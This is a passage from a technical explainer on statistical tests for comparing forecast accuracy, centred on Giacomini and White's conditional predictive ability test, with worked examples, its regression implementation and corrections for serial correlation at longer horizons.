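The new critical values work well unless there are very few forecasts. Normal critical values get worse for the Diebold–Mariano test as the number of forecasts grows, because n/m rises.

Clark and McCracken also proposed a new encompassing statistic, which divides the sum of c by the mean squared error of g. The usual denominator, the standard error of c, shrinks to zero under the null hypothesis, but the mean squared error does not. In simulations where the extra variable had a true coefficient of 0.2, with m = 100 and n = 40, the new statistic detected it 73% of the time, against 58% for the encompassing t-statistic and 43% for DM, after adjusting for differences in size.

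The choice of test affected the results of Clark and McCracken's own application, which examined whether unemployment helps to predict changes in US inflation. They made 46 quarterly forecasts, from 1987 to 1998, after estimating the first equations on 115 quarters. Adding unemployment lowered the mean squared error only from 0.420 to 0.412. The DM statistic was 0.099, far below its critical value of 0.614, but the new encompassing statistic was 5.19, well above its critical value of 1.02. Clark and McCracken concluded that unemployment probably has some predictive value. They suggested that the DM test lacked the power to detect it, but also reported that both equations failed tests of stability over time.

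The encompassing test can reject even when the smaller model has forecast more accurately so far. If c averages 0.5 and (f − g)² averages 1.2, the mean loss difference is 2(0.5) − 1.2 = −0.2, which favors the smaller model. The rejection concerns only accuracy at the population coefficients, as Clark and McCracken explain in their 2011 survey. A rejection by the conventional DM test is more informative about the forecasts themselves. On Estima's *DMARIANO*, a discussion page for users of a statistics program, Todd Clark advises that such a rejection at a short horizon is a good sign that the larger model is more accurate at the sample size in use.

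The tabulated critical values do not apply to most multi-step forecasts, because the statistic's distribution then depends on unknown features of the data. Clark and McCracken later developed a bootstrap for these cases. It generates many artificial samples in which the smaller model is correct, recomputes the statistic in each, and uses the results as the reference distribution. Testing is also harder for overlapping models, which share some predictors although neither contains the other, because their forecasts may or may not coincide at β\*. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of DM, so the researcher need not first determine which case applies.

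### Diebold's objection

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) argued that much of this literature had misused the test, which he and Mariano had designed to compare forecasts, not models. A researcher comparing models has the whole sample available, and Diebold considered the standard full-sample procedures simpler and more compelling than imitating real-time forecasting.

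Hansen and Timmermann replied that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because such data are scarce. Their reply explains why economists use the test on models but does not justify the practice. Clark and McCracken's simulations support Diebold on power. In the experiment where their new statistic detected the extra variable 73% of the time, an ordinary full-sample test of that variable's coefficients detected it 84% of the time. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015) relates the out-of-sample comparison to the conventional Wald statistics that researchers use to test coefficients.

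The full-sample test loses its advantage when a researcher has searched for a good specification. In one experiment, Clark and McCracken chose the number of lags of each variable by searching for the combination that best balanced fit and simplicity. With an intended size of 10%, the full-sample test rejected a true null about 20% of the time, while two of the out-of-sample tests did so 12% and 14% of the time. So Diebold's case is strong for a researcher who fixed the specification in advance and wants to know about population coefficients, but weaker for one who tried many specifications.

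The original DM test is suitable for choosing between two sets of forecasts if the loss differences meet its assumptions, but a counterexample published in 2020 shows that estimating the models can make them violate those assumptions.

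## The conditional hypothesis of Giacomini and White, 2003–2006

West's null hypothesis concerns forecasts that nobody can actually make, because they use the population coefficients β\*. Giacomini and White proposed a hypothesis about the forecasts that people do make, at the date they make them:

$$H_0:\quad E[\Delta L_{t+\tau}(\hat\beta_t)\mid\mathcal{F}_t]=0\quad\text{almost surely, for every } t .$$

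Here $\hat\beta_t$ stands for the coefficients estimated at date t, and "almost surely" means with probability one. Under this hypothesis, called the conditional null, the two forecasts have the same expected loss whatever the forecaster knows at t, so nothing in the information set helps predict which will be more accurate.

Clark and McCracken trace the idea to Diebold and Mariano, who suggested in 1995 that two models might be equally accurate overall but differ in accuracy over the business cycle. Clark and McCracken credit Giacomini and White with the first theory for testing this when the forecasts may come from estimated models.

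The April 2003 working paper and the 2006 article differ in content and numbering. Theorem 1 of the working paper gives the large-sample distribution of the one-step test, and *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) cites the article's version by the same number. Theorem 4 of the working paper deals with power, but Theorem 4 of the article covers a separate test of the unconditional null, according to McCracken's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (2019). The details and theorem numbers below come from the working paper unless the article is named.

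### Two separate changes

Giacomini and White changed West's hypothesis in two ways. They replaced the population coefficients with estimated ones, and the unconditional expectation with a conditional one. Either change is possible without the other, which gives four hypotheses:

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Population: losses at β\* | $E[\Delta L(\beta^*)]=0$. West's test | $E[\Delta L(\beta^*)\mid\mathcal{F}_t]=0$. Clark and McCracken's 2011 extension of West |
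| Finite-sample: losses at $\hat\beta_t$ | $E[\Delta L(\hat\beta_t)]=0$. Giacomini and White's unconditional test (2006) | $E[\Delta L(\hat\beta_t)\mid\mathcal{F}_t]=0$. Giacomini and White's conditional test (2003 and 2006) |

An example that McCracken uses in his simulations shows how the rows differ. Outcomes vary independently around a mean μ with variance σ². Forecast f is always zero, and g is the average of the latest m outcomes. With unlimited data g would equal μ, and the expected squared-error loss difference would be μ². With m observations it is

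$$E[\Delta L]=\mu^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

The first term is the cost to f of ignoring the mean, and the second is the cost to g of estimating it. With μ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the better forecast depends on the window:

| Estimation window m | Expected loss difference | Better on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.06 | f |
| 25 | 0 | neither |
| 100 | +0.03 | g |
| Unlimited | +0.04 | g |

West's null is false here. The unconditional finite-sample null is true for a window of 25 observations and false for the other windows.

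For the columns, Clark and McCracken use a regression that adds a recession indicator to the constant:

$$\Delta L_{t+\tau}=\alpha_0+\alpha_1R_t+\eta_{t+\tau},$$

where $R_t$ is 1 if the economy is in recession at date t and 0 otherwise. If recessions take up a fraction d of the time, the unconditional null is α₀ + α₁d = 0. The conditional null requires both coefficients to be zero. Suppose that d = 0.2, α₀ = −1 and α₁ = 5. Then f is better by 1 in expansions and g is better by 4 in recessions, but the average loss difference is −1 + 5(0.2) = 0.

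A researcher can also choose a hypothesis between those in the two columns. Zhu and Timmermann (2020) point out in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that the 2006 article does not require the full information set. For instance, conditioning on past inflation alone gives a weaker hypothesis than conditioning on everything known at t.

The Diebold–Mariano test belongs in the unconditional column but in neither row, because it takes the forecasts as given and its hypothesis contains no coefficients. For survey forecasts, the distinction between the rows is meaningless. For estimated models, the same DM statistic can test either hypothesis, depending on which theory justifies its critical values. For example, in the most common comparison of non-nested models, West's theory justifies normal critical values for a test of the hypothesis at β\*. The unconditional test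 in the 2006 article also divides the mean loss difference by a HAC standard error, but its hypothesis concerns losses at the estimated coefficients.

### Why the estimation window stays bounded

The critical values come from large-sample theory, which describes how a statistic behaves as the sample grows without limit. West lets both m and n grow, so the estimated coefficients converge to β\* and the term σ²/m in the example shrinks to zero. In that limit g is better by 0.04, and the theory therefore cannot represent the tie between the two forecasts at m = 25.

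Giacomini and White let only n grow and keep m below a fixed maximum. Each forecast uses at most m observations, however many forecasts the researcher evaluates, so estimation error does not vanish. In the example with m = 25, the average loss difference converges to zero, which is the right answer for someone who will keep using 25 observations.

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the data being "mixing", which means roughly that events far apart in time are almost independent. With a rolling window, a one-step loss difference depends on at most m + 1 consecutive observations: the m used to make the forecasts and the outcome. Applying a fixed formula to a bounded stretch of mixing data produces another mixing series. The loss differences are therefore mixing too, and their averages approach their expected values as n grows.

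This argument does not depend on how the forecaster turns the m observations into a forecast. The method can be Bayesian, or it can be nonparametric, which means it does not assume an equation with a fixed list of coefficients. Zhu and Timmermann note that the setup also covers machine learning. West's theory is narrower because it requires coefficient estimates that approach β\* in a known way.

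The test also allows nested models, because their forecasts continue to differ and the variance of the loss difference does not shrink to zero as it does in West's theory. Theorem 1 still requires a positive variance, so it excludes two methods that always give the same forecast.

The data need not be stationary either. Giacomini and White considered stationarity unrealistic for economic series. Statistical agencies change their definitions, budgets and staff, and laws and technologies change the economy. Their theory allows the distribution of the data to change over time, although it rules out unit roots, as in a random walk, where shocks have permanent effects. The conditional null sets the expected loss difference to zero at every date. This excludes the changing mean that distorts the Diebold–Mariano test, but the variance and other features of the loss difference can still change.

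The theory excludes expanding windows, because m then grows without limit. If the first forecast in the example uses 25 observations and the last uses 1,025, the expected loss difference rises from zero to about 0.039. The two methods tie at the start, but g is better at every later date, as the estimation error that produced the tie gradually disappears. Clark and McCracken call the exclusion of expanding windows the primary weakness of the approach, since many forecasters use all the data they have.

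They developed an alternative for nested linear models that allows both rolling and expanding windows. It treats the extra coefficients as shrinking in proportion to 1/√m. In the example, μ would be c/√m for some constant c, so the two terms in the expected loss difference would be c²/m and σ²/m. Both shrink at the same rate, so the trade-off between them remains however large m becomes. But the method tests only the unconditional finite-sample null, and its critical values require a bootstrap.

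A fixed window has a bounded size, and the 2006 article allows it alongside rolling windows. McCracken later showed that the article's unconditional test is invalid with a fixed window, because every loss difference then contains the same estimation error.

The bounded-window theory is an approximation for cases where n is large relative to m. Clark and McCracken wrote in 2011 that there was little simulation evidence on how large n must be. In the working paper, Giacomini and White simulated one-step forecasts that satisfied the conditional null, using 468 observations in total and windows of 36 to 360. The conditional test rejected slightly less often than intended, and window length made no apparent difference.

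### Choosing a test function

The conditional null covers every variable in the information set, and nobody can check them all. Giacomini and White therefore test one of its consequences. Take any variable $h_t$ whose value the forecaster knows at date t. Given the information set it is a constant, so it can move outside the conditional expectation:

$$E[h_t\,\Delta L_{t+\tau}]=E\big[h_t\,E[\Delta L_{t+\tau}\mid\mathcal{F}_t]\big]=0 .$$

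The researcher picks q such variables, which together form the test function, and tests whether all q average products are zero. For one-step forecasts, the test statistic has a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom in large samples if the conditional null is true.

In the earlier oil-price example, the expected loss difference was −4 when oil was not rising and +4 when it was, and each case occurred half the time. If the test function contains only a constant, the condition is E[ΔL] = 0, which holds here, so the test has no power however long the record. If the test function also includes a variable equal to 1 when oil is rising and 0 otherwise, the average product of that variable and the loss difference is ½(4) = 2 rather than 0, and the test will detect the pattern in a long enough record.

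A poor choice can miss the pattern even when it includes the right variable. Suppose that the oil price falls by one unit, stays the same or rises by one unit, with equal probability. Forecast g is better by 1 when the price moves in either direction, and f is better by 2 when it does not move. The average loss difference is (1 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0. The average product with the price change is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(-1)(1)+(0)(-2)+(1)(1)\big]=0 .$$

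A test function consisting of a constant and the price change therefore has no power. The square of the price change would have power, since its average product with the loss difference is 2/3.

Zhu and Timmermann observe that if the conditional null is false, some test function can always detect the violation. One such function is the conditional expectation $E[\Delta L_{t+\tau}\mid\mathcal{F}_t]$. Its average product with the loss difference equals the average of its square, which is positive unless the expectation is always zero. But a researcher who knew this expectation would not need the test. In practice, a failure to reject is evidence only about the variables in the test function.

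Giacomini and White suggest conditioning on measures of past relative performance and on variables such as business-cycle indicators. The forecaster must know the values of these variables at the forecast date. Official dates for US recessions usually come out months after the event, so they do not qualify.

Giacomini and White's simulations and application use a constant and the latest loss difference as the test function. A test with this pair can detect some changes that a test of the average misses. In the earlier example, g was better by 1 in the first half of the record and f by 1 in the second half, with independent noise of variance 1. The overall average loss difference is zero, but neighboring loss differences usually come from the same half, so their average product is about 1. With 100 one-step forecasts, the joint statistic would be roughly 25, far above the 5% critical value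 of 5.99. In the working paper's simulations, tests at the 10% level with the same test function detected a first autocorrelation of between 0.15 and 0.2 in the loss difference more than half the time.

Adding more variables guards against missing a pattern but reduces power against each particular one. Suppose that one variable is informative enough for its own test statistic to be centered on 2.8 instead of zero, and that the others are independent of it and useless. The power of a 5% test then falls as follows:

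| Variables in the test function | 5% critical value | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 80% |
| 2 | 5.99 | 71% |
| 4 | 9.49 | 59% |
| 10 | 18.31 | 43% |

Trying ten variables one at a time and reporting the best result produces too many false rejections. If the ten tests were independent and the null were true, at least one would reject at the 5% level about 40% of the time. For researchers with no particular variables in mind, Giacomini and White point to methods by Herman Bierens and by Maxwell Stinchcombe and White that have power against every departure from the null in large samples. To identify which variables were responsible for a rejection, they suggest procedures that control the share of false discoveries.

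Zhu and Timmermann also dispute whether estimated forecasts can satisfy the conditional null at all.

### Evaluating the method instead of the model

Giacomini and White argue that a forecaster should evaluate the whole forecasting method because every part of it affects the errors. A good model can forecast badly if its coefficients are estimated imprecisely or change over time. West's test would still tend to favor the good model. If f comes from a correctly specified model, then at β\* it equals the true conditional mean, and no other forecast based on the same information can have a lower expected squared error. This holds even if the model has too many coefficients to estimate well from the available data.

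West's hypothesis also cannot distinguish between two estimators that converge to the same value. In the example with μ = 0.2, suppose a third forecaster multiplies the average of the latest m outcomes by m/(m + 25), as a Bayesian who expected μ to be close to zero might. As m grows, the factor approaches one, so this forecast is identical to g at the population coefficient and West's null is automatically true. But at m = 25 the factor is one half, and the expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable σ² by 0.02, half from bias and half from estimation noise, compared with 0.04 for both f and g. The third forecast is therefore more accurate than either, although it differs from g only in how μ is estimated.

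The working paper's application makes a similar comparison with monthly US data from 1959 to 1998. Two of the methods started from the same regression, with 145 predictors and past values of the series being forecast. One deleted predictors through a sequence of significance tests, while the other kept them all and used a Bayesian prior to shrink their coefficients toward zero. For four measures of real activity at three horizons, shrinkage outperformed a simple autoregression in 11 of 12 comparisons. The method that deleted predictors lost to every other method, including a naive random walk forecast, in most cases.

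Giacomini and White attribute its poor performance to models that were still too large, some with 40 or more predictors, and that changed each time the window moved. They caution against generalizing from these results, because having so many predictors relative to the sample size favors shrinkage.

Because the test evaluates the whole forecasting method, it is less useful to anyone trying to understand the economy. When g wins, the test does not show whether the reason is its predictors, its estimation procedure or its window. Giacomini and White accept that West's null is appropriate for finding out which model better approximates the process that generates the data. Even for a forecaster, the result applies only to the window tested. In the example, a researcher who found no difference between f and g with 25 observations would be wrong to conclude that the choice does not matter with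 100.

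## Running the one-step test as a regression

For one-step forecasts, the conditional test needs only averages of products, so any program that fits a regression can compute it. Giacomini and White considered this a practical advantage over earlier tests for nested models, whose critical values vary by application.

### From products to a chi-squared statistic

Multiplying each of the q variables in the test function $h_t$ by the next loss difference gives q products:

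$$Z_{t+1}=h_t\,\Delta L_{t+1}.$$

If the test function contains a constant and one other variable, the first product is the loss difference itself and the second is the loss difference times that variable. Under the conditional null, both have expectation zero. The researcher averages each product over the n forecasts to get $\bar Z$, and then needs a measure of how much those averages would vary by chance. The test uses the second-moment matrix,

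$$\hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum_t Z_{t+1}Z_{t+1}' .$$

The diagonal of this q × q matrix holds the average square of each product, and the other entries hold the average of one product times another. The formula does not subtract the means, because the null hypothesis sets them to zero. The test statistic is

$$T=n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z .$$

With a single variable, T is $n\bar Z^2/\hat\Omega$, the square of a t-statistic. With several, the inverse matrix scales each average by its variance and allows for correlation between the averages. This scaling gives T its large-sample chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. Statistics built this way are called Wald statistics.

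Suppose that a researcher has 200 one-step forecasts and that the economy is in one of two states at each forecast date, 100 times each. The variable $s_t$ is +1 in the first state and −1 in the second. The loss difference averages +0.3 in the first state and −0.3 in the second, with a variance of 1 around each average. With $h_t=(1,s_t)'$, the averages are:

| State | Forecasts | Mean of ΔL | Mean of sΔL | Mean of ΔL² |
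|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = +1 | 100 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 1.09 |
| s = −1 | 100 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 1.09 |
| Both | 200 | 0 | +0.3 | 1.09 |

Both diagonal entries of $\hat\Omega$ are 1.09, because s² is always 1. The other entries are the mean of sΔL², which is zero because the two states cancel. The statistic is therefore

$$T=\frac{200\,(0^2+0.3^2)}{1.09}=16.5 .$$

The test statistic is far above the 5% critical value of 5.99. If the conditional null were true, a value this large would occur in about one in 3,900 samples. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is exactly 0, because the average loss difference is 0.

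The coding of the states does not affect T, which would still be 16.5 with two indicators instead, one for each state. Each state would then contribute 100(0.09)/1.09 = 8.26, so the test adds up the evidence against equal accuracy from the two states, regardless of which forecast does better in each. The test cannot include a constant along with both indicators, because the indicators always sum to one and $\hat\Omega$ would have no inverse.

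The same quantities determine the power of the test. Hoga and Dimitriadis show in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* that when the null is slightly false, T approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. Its noncentrality parameter is nμ′Ω⁻¹μ, where μ is the expected value of Z. If the true state averages are ±0.3, this parameter grows by about 0.083 per forecast. A 5% test with two variables needs a value of about 9.6 for 80% power, which takes roughly 117 forecasts. If the true averages are only ±0.15, it takes about 440.

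Measurement error in the outcome, such as the error in official GDP estimates, lowers power by making Ω larger. If the error doubles Ω, the researcher needs about twice as many forecasts for the same power. Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that under squared-error loss, scoring forecasts against an imperfect measurement leaves the expected loss difference unchanged as long as nothing known at the forecast date predicts the measurement error. This result does not hold for absolute-error loss, so noisy measurement can change which forecast appears better.

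### Why no autocovariances are needed

The long-run variance of a series includes its autocovariances, but $\hat\Omega$ leaves them out. The conditional null justifies this. Since $h_t$ is known at date t,

$$E[Z_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=h_t\,E[\Delta L_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=0 .$$

A series whose next value has expectation zero given everything known so far is a martingale difference sequence. Its values can't be correlated over time. At date t the forecaster already knows $Z_{t+1-j}$ for every j ≥ 1, so it can move outside the inner expectation:

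$$E[Z_{t+1}Z_{t+1-j}']=E\big[E[Z_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]\;Z_{t+1-j}'\big]=0 .$$

All the autocovariances are zero, and the researcher has no bandwidth to choose.

The argument requires the forecaster to know the previous loss difference when making the next forecast. If a statistical office publishes each quarter's figure after forecasters have issued their next forecast, the latest loss difference is missing from the information set, and neighboring products can be correlated even if the null is true. The forecasts are then effectively two steps ahead, so the test needs lagged covariances, as it does at longer horizons.

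Electricity prices raise a similar problem. In many European markets, an auction sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day at once, so forecasters predict all 24 from the same information. An unexpected drop in wind power can cause errors in several neighboring hours. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, recommend either running a separate test for each hour or combining the day's errors into one daily loss. Either way, each test uses one observation per day.

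Whether the test can leave out autocovariances also depends on which null hypothesis the researcher wants to test. Suppose that the state in the earlier example persists from one forecast to the next with probability 0.95. The loss differences are then autocorrelated, and their long-run variance is about 2.71 instead of 1.09. A 5% test that uses only a constant and no autocovariances rejects about 21% of the time. Rejecting the conditional null is correct because it is false, but rejecting the unconditional null is a mistake because the two forecasts are equally accurate on average. Hoga and Dimitriadis consider the simple matrix reasonable for both kinds of one-step test, citing Diebold and Mariano's advice to use no lags at that horizon. The example suggests, however, that a researcher interested only in average accuracy should use a HAC estimator when relative performance might persist.

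### Two shortcuts using R²

Giacomini and White give two ways to compute the statistic from a regression's uncentered R², which is the sum of squared fitted values divided by the sum of squares of the dependent variable. For a regression with a constant, most programs instead print the centered R², which subtracts the dependent variable's mean from both series before squaring.

The first shortcut uses an odd regression in which the dependent variable is the number 1 at every date and the predictors are the q products in Z, with no separate constant. Least squares gives the coefficients $\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z$, and the sum of squared fitted values is

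$$\Big(\sum Z\Big)'\Big(\sum ZZ'\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum Z\Big)=n\,\bar Z'\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z=T .$$

The sum of squares of the dependent variable is n, so R² is T/n and nR² is exactly T. In the two-state example, R² is 0.09/1.09 = 0.0826, and multiplying by 200 gives 16.5. If the program adds its own constant, the regression fits perfectly and the result is meaningless.

Since R² cannot exceed 1, T cannot exceed the number of forecasts. In the four invented quarters introduced at the start, the squared-error loss differences are −4, −4, +5 and +3, and oil prices rise in the last two. Using a constant and the oil indicator, T is 3.88, close to the maximum of 4. Although the pattern is very clear, the test cannot reject with four forecasts because its critical value is 5.99.

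The second shortcut is a more natural regression, with the loss difference as the dependent variable and the test function as the predictors:

$$\Delta L_{t+1}=h_t'\beta+\eta_{t+1}.$$

In the two-state example, the estimated constant is 0 and the coefficient on s is 0.3, so every fitted value is +0.3 or −0.3. The squared fitted values sum to 18, the squared loss differences sum to 218, and nR² is 200(18/218) = 16.5 again.

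The two shortcuts agree here because the mean of ΔL² is the same in both states. In general, the second one replaces $\hat\Omega$ with

$$\hat\sigma^2H,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum\Delta L_{t+1}^2,\qquad H=\frac1n\sum h_th_t' .$$

The second statistic is valid if the loss difference has constant conditional variance σ², meaning that nothing known at date t helps predict its square. The expected value of $h_th_t'\Delta L_{t+1}^2$ then equals σ² times the expected value of $h_th_t'$. Giacomini and White suggest that when this assumption is reasonable, the chi-squared distribution may approximate the distribution of the second statistic better than that of the first.

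Using the ordinary R² in the second shortcut can hide a large difference in accuracy. Suppose the loss difference averages +0.3 in both states, so g is better on average in each. The uncentered R² is still 0.0826 and nR² is 16.5, but the ordinary R² is 0 because the state explains none of the variation around the overall mean. The ordinary R² leaves out the constant's contribution, so using it tests only whether relative accuracy differs between states.

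### A Wald test on the coefficients

Most researchers would instead run the second regression and ask the program to test whether all the coefficients are zero, with a covariance matrix that is robust to changing variance. This gives almost the same statistic. The least-squares coefficients are

$$\hat\beta=H^{-1}\bar Z .$$

The robust estimate of their covariance matrix is

$$\hat V=\frac1n H^{-1}\hat\Omega_eH^{-1},\qquad \hat\Omega_e=\frac1n\sum h_th_t'\,\hat\eta_{t+1}^2,$$

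where $\hat\eta$ are the residuals. The Wald statistic for the hypothesis β = 0 is

$$W=\hat\beta'\hat V^{-1}\hat\beta
=n\,\bar Z'H^{-1}\,H\hat\Omega_e^{-1}H\,H^{-1}\bar Z
=n\,\bar Z'\hat\Omega_e^{-1}\bar Z .$$

The H matrices cancel, so W has the same formula as T except for the middle matrix. In T this matrix is $\hat\Omega$, the average of $h_th_t'\Delta L_{t+1}^2$, and W replaces the squared loss differences with squared residuals. If the null is true, the coefficients approach zero in large samples, so the residuals approach the loss differences and the two statistics converge.

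In the two-state example, the average squared residual is 1 instead of 1.09, so W is 200(0.09)/1 = 18. Many programs multiply the robust covariance matrix by n/(n − q), which lowers W to 17.8. Some then divide W by q and report an F statistic of 8.9, for which the 5% critical value is about 3.04.

The choice between residuals and loss differences matters more in short records. Least squares makes the residuals as small as possible, so using them tends to understate the variance and increase the statistic. If a program assumes constant variance, the residual version is exactly nR²/(1 − R²), where R² comes from the second shortcut. Suppose that the loss differences are independent and normal with mean zero and constant variance, and that the test function contains a constant and one unrelated variable. With the chi-squared critical value of 5.99, the actual sizes are:

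| Forecasts | Using loss differences, nR² | Using residuals, nR²/(1 − R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| 40 | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

With 20 forecasts, the residual version rejects a true null almost twice as often as intended. Under these assumptions, the F version with its own critical values would reject it exactly 5% of the time.

Applied researchers commonly describe the test in regression form. Lago and colleagues regress the loss difference on its own past values and a constant. *Neural networks in day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (2020) states the null hypothesis that all the coefficients are zero. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of forecasts of Singapore's GDP growth, likewise applies a Wald test to the coefficients, explicitly including the intercept. Leaving the intercept out of the test would produce the same error as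 using the ordinary R².

Lago and colleagues also suggest computing two one-sided p-values, as researchers often do for the Diebold–Mariano test, but T has no sign because it is built from squares. In the two-state example, the test rejects strongly although g is better in one state and f in the other, so neither one-sided conclusion would describe the result. The coefficients show that g's expected advantage is 0.3 when s is +1 and −0.3 when s is −1.

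Software named after Giacomini and White may not run the conditional test. *Statistical Analysis of Autoregressive Fractionally Integrated Moving Average Models* (2012) describes an R function, gw.test(), whose null hypothesis is that the average loss difference is zero. For one-step forecasts, the function takes the standard error from a regression on a constant. In the two-state example, it would find no difference between the forecasts.

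### Changing variance and the lagged loss difference

The second shortcut can be badly wrong when the variance of the loss difference changes with the test function. Suppose the conditional null is true and the economy is in recession 10% of the time. The loss difference has a variance of 9 in recessions and 1 in expansions, for an average of 0.1(9) + 0.9(1) = 1.8. The shortcut uses 1.8 for both, which is a fifth of the correct value in recessions. With a constant and a recession indicator as the test function, a nominal 5% test rejects about 30% of the time in large samples. If the two variances are swapped, it rejects about 2% of the time. The first shortcut and the robust Wald test allow for these differences and have the correct size in large samples.

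Squared-error loss makes constant variance unlikely even if the outcome itself is equally uncertain at every date. Expanding the two squares gives

$$\Delta L_{t+1}=(g_t-f_t)(2Y_{t+1}-f_t-g_t).$$

Both forecasts are known at date t, so the only uncertainty comes from the outcome, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta L_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t)=4(f_t-g_t)^2\operatorname{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t).$$

The loss difference therefore varies more when the forecasts are further apart. In the earlier example, one forecast was always c above the true conditional mean and the other always c below it, so the gap and the variance stayed constant. The gap between forecasts from two estimated models usually changes over time, and the variance changes with it.

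This causes no trouble when the test function contains only a constant, because the shortcut then needs only the average of ΔL². It becomes a problem when the test function includes the latest loss difference, as in Giacomini and White's simulations and application. Forecasts from rolling windows change gradually, so two forecasts that are far apart this month are usually far apart next month. A large loss difference, positive or negative, therefore tends to be followed by another large one, although its sign does not help predict the sign of the next.

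The second product in Z is now $\Delta L_{t+1}\Delta L_t$. Its variance is the average of $\Delta L_{t+1}^2\Delta L_t^2$, which the shortcut replaces with the square of the average of $\Delta L^2$. Suppose the gap between the forecasts is normally distributed around zero and changes very slowly, and the outcome has constant conditional variance. The true variance is then about three times the one the shortcut uses, because the average fourth power of a mean-zero normal variable is three times its squared variance. The nominal 5% test therefore rejects a true null about 22% of the time. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, found a similar distortion in simulations that ignored the changing variance.

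The R function documented in *gw test* also uses a constant and the lagged loss difference as its default test function. With that choice, the researcher should use the first shortcut or a robust covariance matrix rather than the second shortcut or the F statistic that regression programs print by default.

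## Running the test at longer horizons: serially correlated residuals

For forecasts τ steps ahead, the regression looks almost the same as before:

$$\Delta L_{t+\tau}=h_t'\beta+\eta_{t+\tau}.$$

Under the conditional null, β is zero and the residual η equals the loss difference. For one-step forecasts, this rules out autocorrelation because the forecaster already knows the previous loss difference. For four-step forecasts, the forecaster does not yet know the three loss differences just before the target date, so the residuals can be correlated at lags one to three.

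### Which lags are correlated

As before, let $Z_{t+\tau}=h_t\,\Delta L_{t+\tau}$ be the products that the test averages. The product from j periods earlier depends on the outcome at date t + τ − j. If j is at least τ, the forecaster knows that outcome at t, so

$$E[Z_{t+\tau}Z_{t+\tau-j}']=E\big[E[Z_{t+\tau}\mid\mathcal F_t]\;Z_{t+\tau-j}'\big]=0 .$$

If j is smaller than τ, the earlier outcome still lies in the future at t, so the earlier product cannot be moved outside the inner expectation and the covariance need not be zero. The products can therefore be correlated at lags 1 to τ − 1 even when the null is true. Giacomini and White call such a series "finitely correlated".

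The autocorrelation that matters is that of the products, so it depends on the test function as well as on the residuals. Take the earlier pair of four-step forecasts that miss the true mean by c in opposite directions, and add a state variable s, equal to +1 or −1, that is independent of the shocks. A nominal 5% test that ignores autocorrelation then has these actual sizes in large samples:

| Test function | Long-run variance divided by ordinary variance | Actual size |
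|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 33% |
| Constant, and a state drawn afresh each period | 4 and 1 | 28% |
| Constant, and a state that persists with probability 0.95 | 4 and 3.5 | 45% |

When s is persistent, its products with the loss difference are almost as autocorrelated as the loss differences themselves. Most variables that researchers want to condition on, such as business-cycle indicators, are persistent. If s changes at random, the products are uncorrelated, however much the loss differences overlap.

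### Why the coefficients survive and the standard errors do not

Least squares gives the right coefficients in large samples if each residual is uncorrelated with the test function of the same forecast, $E[h_t\eta_{t+\tau}]=0$. Correlation between residuals at different dates does not affect this condition, only how much the estimated coefficients vary from sample to sample.

Ordinary standard errors assume constant variance and no autocorrelation. Heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors allow the variance to change but still assume no autocorrelation. Both nR² shortcuts also leave out the autocovariances, and Giacomini and White state these shortcuts only for one-step forecasts.

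Correcting for serial correlation can change the test's conclusion. In the earlier two-state example with 200 forecasts, the robust Wald statistic was 18. Suppose those were four-step forecasts, with residuals made of four equal shocks and a state that persists with probability 0.95. The long-run variance of sη is then about 3.52 instead of 1, and the statistic falls to 18/3.52 = 5.1, below the critical value of 5.99.

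Generalized least squares would remove the autocorrelation, but here too it can bias the coefficients. With two-step forecasts, the simple version that subtracts a fraction ρ of the previous observation regresses

$$\Delta L_{t+2}-\rho\,\Delta L_{t+1}\quad\text{on}\quad h_t-\rho\,h_{t-1}.$$

This pairs $h_t$ with $\Delta L_{t+1}$, the loss difference between two forecasts made at $t-1$. One of the two shocks in their errors has occurred by date $t$, so $h_t$ may reflect it.

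Suppose $h_t$ is the latest observed loss difference, $\Delta L_t$. With two equal shocks, loss differences have a correlation of ½ at lag 1 and zero beyond, so the true coefficient of $\Delta L_{t+2}$ on $\Delta L_t$ is zero. If ρ = ½ and the variance of $\Delta L_t$ is 1, the covariance between the transformed variables is −½(½) = −¼, and the variance of the transformed regressor is 1 + ¼ − ½ = ¾. The estimated coefficient therefore approaches −⅓, and in a long enough sample the test will reject a true null almost every time. The usual approach is to apply least squares to the untransformed data and correct the covariance matrix.

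### The multi-step statistic

Giacomini and White add the missing autocovariances to the second-moment matrix:

$$\tilde\Omega=\frac1n\sum_t Z_{t+\tau}Z_{t+\tau}'+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{\tau-1}w_{n,j}\sum_t\big[Z_{t+\tau}Z_{t+\tau-j}'+Z_{t+\tau-j}Z_{t+\tau}'\big].$$

Each lag contributes two terms because the covariance between today's first product and last quarter's second product can differ from the covariance the other way round. The weight $w_{n,j}$ may depend on the sample size. The test statistic is again

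$$T=n\,\bar Z'\,\tilde\Omega^{-1}\bar Z .$$

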